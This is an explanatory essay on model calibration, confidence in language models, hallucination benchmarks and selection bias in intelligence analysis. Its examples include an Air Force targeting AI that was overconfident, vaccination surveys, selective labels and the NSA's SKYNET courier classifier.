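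Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrated the launcher detector in the dense region, where one tile in ten holds a launcher, so that a score of 0.9 there meant a 90% chance of a launcher. That score raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 81. In the sparse region, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:999 to 81:999, so a tile scored 0.9 has only about a 7.5% chance of holding a launcher. Engineers can correct for this only if they know the new region's base rate.

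### Overconfident networks and a cheap repair

Neural networks were once considered well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, with an ECE of 16.5%. On most of the image and text datasets they tested, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

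Guo and colleagues suggested that training makes networks overconfident, though they did not claim to have proved it. Training raises the score a network gives the correct label on each training image. Once the network labels almost all of those images correctly, further training can still reduce its measured error by pushing high scores closer to 1. The network then gives similarly high scores to some wrong labels on new images. In one training run, the share of wrong labels on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. Larger networks and weaker restraints on training were associated with larger errors in the probabilities.

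They recommend a repair called temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw totals by a single number, T, before the softmax step, and choose T using labelled images kept out of training. A T above 1 pulls the scores closer together without changing which class comes first, so the labels and the accuracy stay the same. For a yes-or-no label, a T of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1).

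In the worked example, a temperature T of about 5.4 would turn a score of 0.9 into 0.60 and a score of 0.6 into 0.52, and cut the ECE from 0.175 to about 0.016. It would also show how little the original scores separated good outputs from bad ones. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

This still works under the conditions it was designed for. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a drop from 4.46% to 1.17% for a similar network on an easier set of photographs. However, the method assumes that the images engineers use to choose T come from the same source as the images the network later processes, which is often untrue in intelligence work.

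### When conditions change

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a failure of this kind. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second task, while it reported 90% confidence. If it reported 90% for every output, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 65 percentage points.

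The 90% was the program's stated confidence on the task it failed, not its accuracy in the laboratory. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account can't show which of them lowered the accuracy. He didn't say how many images were used or what counted as accurate. His remarks show that a very large gap between confidence and accuracy is possible, but they can't support an estimate of how common such gaps are.

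Lehmann and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a test of 16 encoders, the parts of a vision model that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder, then degraded the test images to imitate cloud and other problems. On two image collections where every encoder received the same colour images, the ECE on clean images was about 0.02 for both trained groups. At the third level of simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for those trained on ordinary photographs.

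So the models built for this kind of imagery became more overconfident than the others. Lehmann and colleagues link this to how the encoders represent a degraded image. Under cloud, the specialised encoders' numerical outputs changed less than the others' but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The classifier therefore received input resembling a familiar clear scene, and its confidence scores stayed high. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, and a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have withheld almost none.

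Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several separately trained classifiers counteracted the damage. A more complex statistical add-on roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. An agency could accept that trade-off for surveillance in winter but find it unsuitable in summer, when more images are clear.

These changes were milder than those in the Air Force test, because the scenes and sensors stayed the same. They were also simulated, and the images came from civil collections on subjects such as land use, so the findings may not carry over in detail to a detector of military vehicles. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites some contrary evidence from earlier work, in which larger models with more training data tended to stay better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*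 (2025) calls the subject "largely under-studied".

Buyers are unlikely to learn from a developer's paper whether a model's confidence scores are calibrated. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers presenting models for satellite imagery and found none that reported a measure of score calibration. Where the word "calibration" appeared, it referred to the sensors.

An analyst's best protection is a recent check of how often the machine's outputs were right under her own working conditions. Suppose colleagues have since established whether 200 outputs with a stated confidence of 0.9 were true. If that confidence was accurate, about 180 should have been right, and anything from 172 to 188 would be within normal variation. If only 150 were right, she should stop treating 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance of being right, whatever the supplier's figures were.

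### Three kinds of confidence in a language model

A language model's "confidence" can mean any of three quantities, and a screen that shows only a percentage may not indicate which one.

The first comes from token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. If the question has fixed options, software can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. For an open question, software can show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of "true", which researchers call P(True). These figures measure how probable the model makes one continuation of the text relative to others, and the more probable continuation may or may not be true.

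The second kind is confidence stated in words, such as "I am 90% sure". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is just more generated text, because a model learns from its training data how people express confidence, not how often its own answers are right. The two kinds can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that starts the answer with "0." and reads the probability of each digit that could come next. If the probabilities are 0.6 for a 9, 0.3 for an 8 and 0.1 for a 5, the method takes the midpoint of each digit's range (0.95, 0.85 and 0.55) and averages them, weighted by those probabilities, to get 0.88.

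The third is self-consistency, or agreement across repeated answers. Software runs the same question perhaps ten times and counts how often the most common answer appears. If eight of the ten answers match, the score is 0.8, which measures repeatability.

A model can give consistent estimates that are still inaccurate. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had GPT-4.1 estimate the probability that a learner would get each step of a problem right. Estimates from repeated runs agreed well, with correlations of about 0.77. Their correlation with what the learners did was only 0.03, rising to 0.10 when the model received more context. The extra context also increased the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.47. Analysts should keep this in mind when they give a model more reports, though predicting learners' mistakes is very different from their own work.

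Researchers disagree about which kind of confidence is best. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) favours token probabilities in principle, since they come directly from the model's calculation and don't depend on its ability to describe its own uncertainty. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models trained on people's ratings of their answers sometimes gave confidence in words that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. The same paper reports that confidence in words is close to useless in small models, because over 90% of their stated figures are near the maximum whether the answer is right or wrong.

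*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency, confidence in words and P(True) on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that was already more than a year old. On 50 difficult science questions, self-consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for confidence in words and 0.19 for P(True)), but confidence in words was best for choosing which answers to keep when a user wants few errors among them. With only 50 questions, chance could account for all of these differences. On 50 competition mathematics problems, all three measures were weak. The model gave a readable figure for its confidence on only three problems, averaging 0.92, although it solved almost none of the 50 problems. The paper concludes that none of the measures is reliable enough to be the only basis for withholding an answer.

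Newer training methods haven't removed the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models to be consistent with themselves, cites findings that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. *On the Pitfalls* tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and combined repeated answers with confidence expressed in words. The ECE was 17.6% on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5% on unfamiliar ones. Extra training aimed at calibration cut these to 9.7% and 18.2%, but an average gap of 18 points is still too wide for an analyst to copy a model's percentage into a report. The analyst's questions are also likely to be unfamiliar to the model, because developers rarely have secret reporting to train on.

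### What readers infer from fluent text

Most users never see a token probability, so they judge how likely an answer is to be right from the explanation they read. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far these judgments differ from the model's internal probability. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

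Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and were worse than the models' internal probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the internal probability, readers overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

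The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little to judge by except the prose. The study also used questions chosen to span a wide range of internal confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. An analyst who has watched one airfield for six years would presumably catch more errors. But triage software sends her summaries about places she has never watched, where she is in much the same position as the participants. The remedy of matching the words to the internal probability also helps only where that probability is well calibrated. On unfamiliar material, careful hedging could give a false impression of precision.

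### Checking a published hallucination rate

When an answer comes without a usable confidence score, a reader may fall back on a general error rate for "AI". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (War on the Rocks), put the hallucination rate of frontier models at between 27% and 85% for what they call "short factual queries". For questions about things that don't exist, they say, models make up an answer as much as 94% of the time. Both figures come from the *HalluLens* benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), whose results don't support the way the article uses them.

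Bang and colleagues tested 13 models: Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B), Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo, Gemma 2 (9B and 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. None was newer than 2024, and several were small enough to run on a good desktop computer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were arguably frontier models when they were released, but none of the 13 was by August 2026.

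The percentages also have a different denominator from the one the article implies. Bang and colleagues counted wrong answers as a share of the questions a model attempted, leaving out those it declined. The share of all questions that a model answered wrongly is 100% minus the shares it declined and answered correctly.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of all questions | Accepted an invented name |
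|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 8% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 24% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 73% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 75% | 95% |

The range for "short factual queries" is therefore 8% to 75%, and the model with the fewest wrong answers had so few because it refused five out of six questions. The article's 94% is for Mistral 7B, a small model, on one of two subtasks, where the researchers made up names of species and medicines by mixing real ones. Mistral 7B averaged 86% over both subtasks, and the largest Llama averaged 7%.

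Kane and Chaudhry's wider argument, that the Pentagon lacks the staff and facilities to evaluate what it buys, doesn't rest on these numbers. But the 27% to 85% error rates were measured on different software from what an analyst would use, and on a different task. The benchmark tests how well a model recalls Wikipedia without access to any documents. Much intelligence work involves giving a model documents to summarize. Bang and colleagues cite a separate benchmark of news summaries, on which GPT-4o contradicted or added to its source only 1.5% of the time in December 2024.

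That lower figure also needs careful interpretation. Bang and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if it conflicts with the model's training data or with the text supplied, so a faithful summary of a false report does not count as one. In tests they describe, models often relied on common knowledge when the supplied text contradicted it. A report that an army has done something nobody expected is such a text, and it may be the most valuable one in the set.

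### From scores to a written judgement

At the airfield in the first section, a language model condensed the detections into "fourteen transport aircraft", removing the uncertainty before an analyst wrote anything. If each of the fourteen boxes had a calibrated score of 0.87, the expected number of real aircraft among them would be about twelve. If the errors were also independent, the chance that all fourteen boxes were right would be 14%. In practice, errors on one image tend to occur together, because the same haze covers the whole runway.

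UK analysts have two standard ways of expressing uncertainty. The Probability Yardstick is a fixed vocabulary for how probable something is, so that "likely" means much the same from one report to the next. An Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR) conveys how sound the basis for a judgement is. Analysts may judge an attack unlikely on excellent evidence or on almost none, and a minister should plan differently in the two cases. A detector's confidence score of 0.87 doesn't translate directly into either measure, because it applies to one box on one image, whereas the analysts are judging a government's intentions.

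Hughes and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), propose simplifying technical measures in stages. Analysts would start with several, such as error rates, precision and recall at different thresholds, and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and combine those into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help them choose the Yardstick term and word the AnCR statement.

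The case for doing this is practical. Ministers have little time, and one official interviewed for the study thought that a report had failed if reading it took any special skill. Analysts already compress what they know about human sources in a similar way. Hughes and colleagues also want the technical detail to remain available on request, perhaps in an annex.

Still, the first reduction loses information that changes what an output means. Suppose two detectors each examine 1,000 sites, 100 of which hold launchers.

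- Detector A finds only 10 of the launchers but raises no false alarms.
- Detector B finds all 100 launchers and raises 90 false alarms.

A and B are each right about 910 sites, which makes them 91% accurate, and each could have produced the same results every month for two years. A single "statistical confidence" rating would treat them alike. But a flag from A is practically proof, while its failure to flag a site is almost no evidence that the site is empty. B's flags are right only 53% of the time, but a site it leaves unflagged is almost certainly empty. If the minister wants to know whether a valley is clear of launchers, only B can support an answer.

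Accuracy and consistency also leave out calibration and provenance. A model can be 91% accurate for years while its scores don't indicate which 9% of its outputs are wrong. From provenance, an analyst would learn that two agreeing models were trained on the same photographs. If a low rating affects both the Yardstick term and the AnCR statement, a reader may discount the assessment twice for the same weakness, first because the event now sounds less probable and again because the evidence sounds poor.

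A better way to simplify the machine's figures would start from the claim in the report. The analyst needs the precision of a flag in current conditions if her judgement depends on something being present, or the hit rate and the share of the area the machine examined if it depends on something being absent. She can give the minister the one figure that bears on his decision, in words, and put the others in the annex. This takes more thought than a standard rating, and different offices might do it differently, which is a real drawback because the Yardstick is meant to provide a common language.

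### When to tell the reader that AI was used

Hughes and colleagues make disclosure depend on how much the machine contributed to the judgement. The reader should know about the software if an error in its output could make the whole assessment invalid, but mentioning it may burden the reader for no benefit if it only helped to corroborate a source. Their interviewees generally thought that stating that AI had played a part would be enough in most cases, because the analyst remains responsible for weighing its limitations. They also saw a risk in saying too much, since a detailed account of an impressive tool may lead a decision-maker to give it extra weight and neglect other sources. The study recommends that the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment set a formal threshold.

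A workable test is to suppose the output is wrong and ask whether the judgement would still hold. If the aircraft count came from a detector and the assessment also rests on an intercepted order and a human source, the judgement might still hold, and a brief mention of the detector is enough. If the count is the only evidence of a build-up, the analyst should state that a machine produced it, how often such counts have been right in similar conditions, and whether a person has looked at the image.

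The test works badly for software that chose what the analyst saw. She can imagine the count being wrong, but not what she would have concluded from 880 sites she never opened. An official who considers each use of software separately may also think it minor, even though the whole report depends on a ranking, a translation and a summary. Hughes and colleagues warn that one model's errors can become another's input, and that a biased model can influence the collection of similarly biased data and then assign higher confidence to its own predictions. For a ranked list, stating how many sites the software ranked and how many a person examined is more useful than giving a confidence rating.

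## Sampling and selection: what the machine saw and what it missed

Selection is any process that gives some cases a better chance than others of being collected, labelled, retrieved or checked. If an analyst tells a minister that software ranked 900 sites and that she opened 20 of them, she leaves out earlier selection. Someone chose the 900 sites, and cloud hid some of them on the day. Selection does little harm when the missing cases resemble the ones that remain, but intelligence analysts can rarely count on that because the people they study often try to hide.

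### Where selection enters

| Stage | Error it can cause | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors cover some places and times | An unwatched area looks quiet | What share of the area did sensors cover, and at what hours? |
| Some people report and others don't | Talkative groups stand in for everyone | Who would have known about this and kept silent? |
| Annotators label some examples for training | The detector learns only the familiar kinds of target | How did the builders of the training set find their examples? |
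| A search retrieves some documents | Reports in other words never appear | What comes back if I search in the other side's terms and language? |
| A summary keeps some points | A lone conflicting report drops out | Which of the source reports disagree with this paragraph? |
| Reviewers check some outputs | The known error rate covers only the kind they checked | Who chose the outputs to check, and on what basis? |

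These losses multiply. Suppose satellites photograph areas containing 80% of an enemy's launchers, 90% of those launchers are in the open, and a detector flags 95% of the visible ones. The analyst has time to open 60% of the correct flags, and the weekly summary keeps 90% of the launchers she confirms. The summary then covers about 37% of the launchers (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90). The supplier's 95% figure is correct, but raising it to 99% would increase the summary's coverage by less than two percentage points. Giving the analyst time to open every flag would increase coverage to about 62%.

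Agencies know about the gaps in their collection. The national-security blog emptywheel, in its notes on a leaked GCHQ research document, observes that holes in the data affected the agency's machine learning. It also mentions a problem with labels. Researchers need the content of calls to establish what phone metadata (who called whom, when and from where) means, but they often have only the metadata. A model trained on calls with known content may therefore learn mostly about people the agency could already listen to.

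Human reporting has similar gaps. If people in a market town post about passing convoys but people in the next valley have no phone signal, a program that counts posts will place the convoys in the town. The number of posts depends on phone signal and people's willingness to post, as well as on convoy traffic.

Losses in a search are harder to notice because the search still returns a full page of results. Suppose an archive holds 50 reports about a missile unit on the move. Thirty use the word "launcher", and the other 20, from human sources, describe long lorries under canvas. A keyword search for "launcher" finds only the first 30. A search that compares meanings might recover some of the others, but such systems commonly pass only the best few matches to a language model. If the model receives ten, its summary is based on a fifth of the reports. If nine of those ten describe an exercise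 and one describes a delivery of live ammunition, a short summary may leave out the delivery, which may be what a warning analyst most needed to read about.

### Why a bigger archive can mislead

An agency that worries about gaps may respond by collecting more. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for how much this helps. It applies whenever someone uses the average of the recorded cases to estimate the average of a whole population:

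error = correlation between being recorded and the quantity measured × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of the quantity

In symbols:

Ḡₙ − Ḡ_N = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Ḡₙ is the average over the n recorded cases, Ḡ_N is the average over all N cases, and f is the share recorded, n/N. σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the quantity varies from case to case. ρ is the correlation between the quantity and an indicator R, which is 1 for a recorded case and 0 otherwise. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

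The average of the recorded cases differs from the population average by the covariance between R and the quantity, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no indicator with share f is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The formula holds however the records were collected, whether through a careful survey or by intercepting messages. It assumes that each recorded value is correct, so it does not account for errors such as a detector mislabelling lorries.

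Suppose a region has a million phones, and half of them cross a district border in a given week. An agency records 52.5% of the phones that crossed and 47.5% of those that stayed, half a million in total. The correlation between crossing and being recorded is then 0.05. The fraction recorded, f, is 0.5, so the middle term, √((1 − f)/f), is 1. The standard deviation, σ, is 0.5 for an even split. The error is therefore 0.05 × 1 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, and the records show 52.5% of phones crossing the border instead of 50%.

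A random sample of 400 phones has a typical error of 0.5 ÷ √400, which is also 2.5 points. The half million records are therefore worth a random sample of about 400. The general rule is

equivalent random sample ≈ f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With the same correlation, an estimate from recording 80% of the phones would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 1,600, and recording 10% would be equivalent to a random sample of about 44. Halving the correlation quadruples the equivalent sample size, so an agency may gain more by making its collection more even than by recording more phones.

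The large archive is also more dangerous than the small sample because it looks precise. The textbook margin of error for half a million records is about 0.14 points either way. An analyst who used it would report that between 52.4% and 52.6% of phones crossed the border, and would be wrong by 18 times her stated margin. Meng summarizes the paradox as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". He shows that the error, measured in units of ordinary sampling error, is ρ × √(N − 1), so for a given correlation it grows with the population. The error is 50 units in this example, and would be 500 in a population of 100 million with the same correlation.

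Nobody can estimate ρ from the records alone, because R is 1 for all of them. The agency has to look at some phones it did not record, or wait until the truth comes out some other way, as it does for polls when an election is held. Meng compared a large survey with the 2016 US presidential result and found a correlation of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeated the comparison for 2024. In the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, the errors for Trump reached more than 10 standard deviations. In Vermont and Wyoming, where samples were small, they stayed within the normal range. Errors for Kamala Harris followed the pattern less strongly.

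The formula applies to averages, including shares and rates. Meng notes that finding an equivalent for a maximum or minimum is an open problem. An analyst searching for a single hidden launcher therefore can't use the formula's arithmetic, though its warning about uneven coverage still applies.

### The vaccination surveys

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues tested the idea in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021). They compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with the official count of people who had received a dose.

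| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a week | close to the official count |

The smallest survey was the most accurate because its organisers chose respondents more carefully. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a survey with 250,000 respondents could be no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

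Similar comparisons elsewhere mostly agree. In India, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700, though both overestimated vaccination. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 surveys of vaccination among German adults under 60. Their estimates ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high, with a median absolute error of 9.8 points. Sampling chance could not plausibly explain the error in 29 of the 34.

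Researchers on one of the criticised American surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agreed that large biased datasets call for caution, but said the data defect correlation also includes errors other than biased sampling, such as respondents misremembering a vaccination. A rising correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the sample has got worse. They also argued that the measure doesn't show whether a survey is fit for other purposes, such as tracking trends.

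This is a fair point, and it applies to machine-processed intelligence. A detector that misses a third of the aircraft on a runway every day will still register a doubling in their number. But the analyst needs the bias to stay the same, and someone has to check that it does. In the German vaccination surveys, the bias changed. Seven of the eight surveys that began in the first half of 2021 underestimated vaccination, with a median error of 2.6 points, whereas most of the later ones overestimated it by much more. A reader who followed the trend across those surveys would have concluded that vaccination rose faster than it did.

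### Outcomes known only for the cases someone acted on

A model learns from cases with known outcomes, or labels, but people often discover an outcome only by acting. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains that a bank observes repayment or default only if it makes the loan. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of courts, which can observe whether defendants fail to appear only among those whom judges release on bail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of it in policing, financial auditing and social media moderation.

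*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes the probability the user wants from the one the model learns. The first, P(Y = 1 | X), is the chance that a case is real given its recorded features. The second, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), is that same chance among cases where a person decided to act.

Suppose 1,000 vans pass a checkpoint. Officers search the 100 whose drivers seem nervous and find weapons in 30. Their records list the type of vehicle but not the driver's behavior. A model trained on these records would estimate a 30% chance of weapons for any van. If ten of the 900 unsearched vans also carried weapons, the true rate was 4%.

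Nobody at the checkpoint knows about those ten. From the records alone, the share of vans with weapons could be anywhere from 3% (none of the unsearched vans) to 93% (all of them). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a harder question, whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions, and it also derives only partial results when the decision-maker saw something that the records lack. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the recorded features account for who was selected and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The nervous drivers violate the first assumption, and a rule against searching diplomatic vehicles would violate the second.

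One partial remedy, proposed in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), treats differences in how people decide as a natural experiment. If a strict officer and a lenient one receive similar traffic, the strict officer's searches provide some evidence about the vans that the lenient one let through. The paper describes the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong. At a real checkpoint, the strict officer may well work nights, when the traffic is different.

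*Learning under selective labels* instead uses agreement among experts. Where they consistently decline to act on a type of case, it trains the model on their judgement as though it were the outcome. That may be sensible in a hospital, but if officers at a checkpoint always wave through vans carrying children, the model would learn that such vans never contain weapons, and a smuggler can notice the officers' habit too.

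The direct remedy is to search a few vans at random. If fifty random searches among the 900 found nothing, the 93% would fall to single figures. These searches take up officers' time and delay innocent people, so they need a legal basis as well as a statistical one. Random testing isn't available for a decision such as an air strike.

Acting can also change the outcome, as when a government's response to a warning deters the attack. *Ground(less) Truth* calls this an intervention effect. Sometimes acting leaves no usable label to show whether the original judgment was right. Writing about American drone strikes, emptywheel objected that nobody forced the intelligence agencies to account properly for the unidentified men they killed. An agency that doesn't find out who those men were can't count how many of its identifications were wrong.

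### When outputs direct the next collection

Selection gets worse when a model's outputs decide where an agency looks next. Suppose two valleys contain the same number of hidden launchers, and a satellite pass over either has a 10% chance of finding one. Last year's reports came mostly from the north, so the agency sends 80 of its 100 monthly passes there. It finds about eight launchers in the north and two in the south. A model trained on these detections scores the north four times as high as the south, so the agency keeps sending 80 passes there. As long as this continues, the records will appear to support the original guess that the north has more launchers.

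Dividing finds by passes gives 10% in both valleys, which exposes the mistake. But if the program sends all 100 passes north, nobody can calculate a rate for the south.

The same loop can form when a ranking program learns from which items analysts open and mark as useful. Analysts mostly open items near the top, so the program keeps learning that its top items are useful and gets no evidence about the rest.

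To break the loop, an agency can reserve some effort for places and items the model did not choose. Ten random passes a month would slowly correct the scores for the valleys. But they would make the agency miss some finds whenever the ranking was good, and a commander who wants the satellite over a known missile base will ask why it is photographing an empty hillside. The agency should probably fix the share in advance, because on any given day the random pass will look the least urgent.

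### SKYNET

Leaked NSA slides show most of these problems in one system. *SKYNET* (The Intercept, 2015), a presentation dated June 2012, describes a search of Pakistani phone records for couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts started with about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They computed 80 features of each phone's travel, calls and daily patterns, then looked for phones with features similar to those of the couriers' phones.

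The team had seven known courier examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. To test the method, they held out each pair in turn, trained a classifier on the rest and checked whether it could pick out the held-out pair from among 100,000 random Pakistani phones. They assumed all the random phones belonged to innocent people. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Later the team searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", kept the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns, and added these to the training data.

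| | Known couriers only | With phones from reports added |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate when missing half the couriers | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| That rate applied to 55 million phones | about 99,000 | about 4,400 |
| Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | 5 | 21 |
| Phones already under surveillance in the top 100 | 1 | 6 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 1/9.9 | 1/14 |

The second row is a simple multiplication that doesn't appear in the slides. It gives the number of false flags there would have been if the agency had flagged everyone above the threshold, but the slides describe a ranked list whose top entries analysts examined.

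The miss rate is based on only seven couriers. Even if those seven were a random sample, missing three or four of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. They were hardly a random sample, because the NSA had already identified them. A courier who had avoided notice, perhaps by leaving his phone at home, could not be among them. The false alarm rate of 0.008% is also based on few cases, eight phones out of 100,000.

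Analysts selected the extra training phones because their travel was already of interest, then trained a classifier that used travel to decide which phones were interesting. The slides don't specify whether the later test included any of the added phones. If it did, the test became easier, because those phones had been selected for travel patterns the classifier was trained to find. After the addition, the false alarm rate improved, but the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by each courier's place in the list) got slightly worse.

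Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and the team took some encouragement from this. It is real evidence that the classifier found a pattern, but the pattern might be whatever had drawn the agency's attention to those phones. The count measures agreement with earlier selection, so it can't reveal couriers the agency had always overlooked.

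The slides highlight the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. They identify its probable owner as Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once, so he had professional reasons to travel and phone as a courier might. The Intercept noted that he already had a watch-list number, which suggests that the government suspected him before the program scored him. The NSA declined to answer questions. The classifier worked if it was meant to find people who move like couriers, but treating a high score as a sign of al-Qaeda membership required evidence that it could distinguish couriers from the journalists who meet the same people. The test with random phones provided little such evidence because it included few of these journalists,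 if any.

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate. Jim Treinen, of the security company ProtectWise, agreed that so little training data could produce over-optimistic results. But he thought it more likely that the program advised human analysts who made the final decisions. A second set of slides published by The Intercept gives his view some support. The slides list the courier models as one of several analytic tools and include a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise travel reports. The NSA team also called its own results preliminary.

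The milder reading of how the agency used the scores may well be right, but Ball's criticism of the test still holds. Human review can remove an innocent person from the top of the list, but it does not help find the couriers whom the classifier ranked millions of places lower.

### An opponent who chooses what to show

Concealment is selection that an opponent carries out on purpose. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites hold launchers, and an agency obtains images of 800 sites. Without concealment, those 800 would include about 80 of the launcher sites. But the opponent knows when the satellites pass and arranges for the agency to see only 50. The agency therefore finds launchers at 6.25% of the sites it sees, when the true share is 10%. The correlation in Meng's formula is −0.25, so images of four-fifths of the sites estimate the share about as accurately as a random sample of about 60 sites would.

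Accidental gaps tend to produce smaller correlations between what is missed and what is there, because cloud covers sites regardless of what they contain. An opponent creates gaps where the analyst most needs to see, so she shouldn't treat a lack of detections as evidence of absence until she has considered how hard it would have been to hide the target from the sensors in use.

Deception goes further and adds false cases. Decoy vehicles, staged radio traffic and planted documents produce records that a machine may process correctly. An inflatable launcher may even receive a high score, because the opponent built it to match the outline the detector learned. An opponent who can influence the public material in a training set might also affect what a model learns.

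Ordinary tests don't measure how well a detector resists deception, because the test images weren't made by someone trying to fool it. An agency can ask a separate team to play the opponent and record how often it succeeds. An analyst judging a single output can consider which of her channels the opponent knows about and has the means to manipulate. Engine heat and fuel deliveries are harder to fake than a shape on the ground. If all the evidence comes from channels the opponent controls, having more of it shouldn't reassure her.

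### One source counted several times

Repetition can make a single report look like many. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a unit has moved, then reads a report that is four times as likely when the unit has moved as when it hasn't. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. Five reports of the same strength from independent observers would multiply her original odds by 4 five times, giving 1,024:9, or about 99%. If all five repeat one original claim, the probability should still be about 31%.

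This kind of copying existed before language models. A newspaper prints a rumour, an informant reads it and passes it on, and two agencies each receive the story and exchange it. Language models make the copies easier to produce and harder to recognise. One person can use a model to turn a claim into fifty posts in several languages, each worded differently and with invented local details. Software that removes duplicates by comparing text will keep many of them. A program that measures how much attention a topic is getting may then raise an alert, and a summary of the posts may describe the claim as widely reported.

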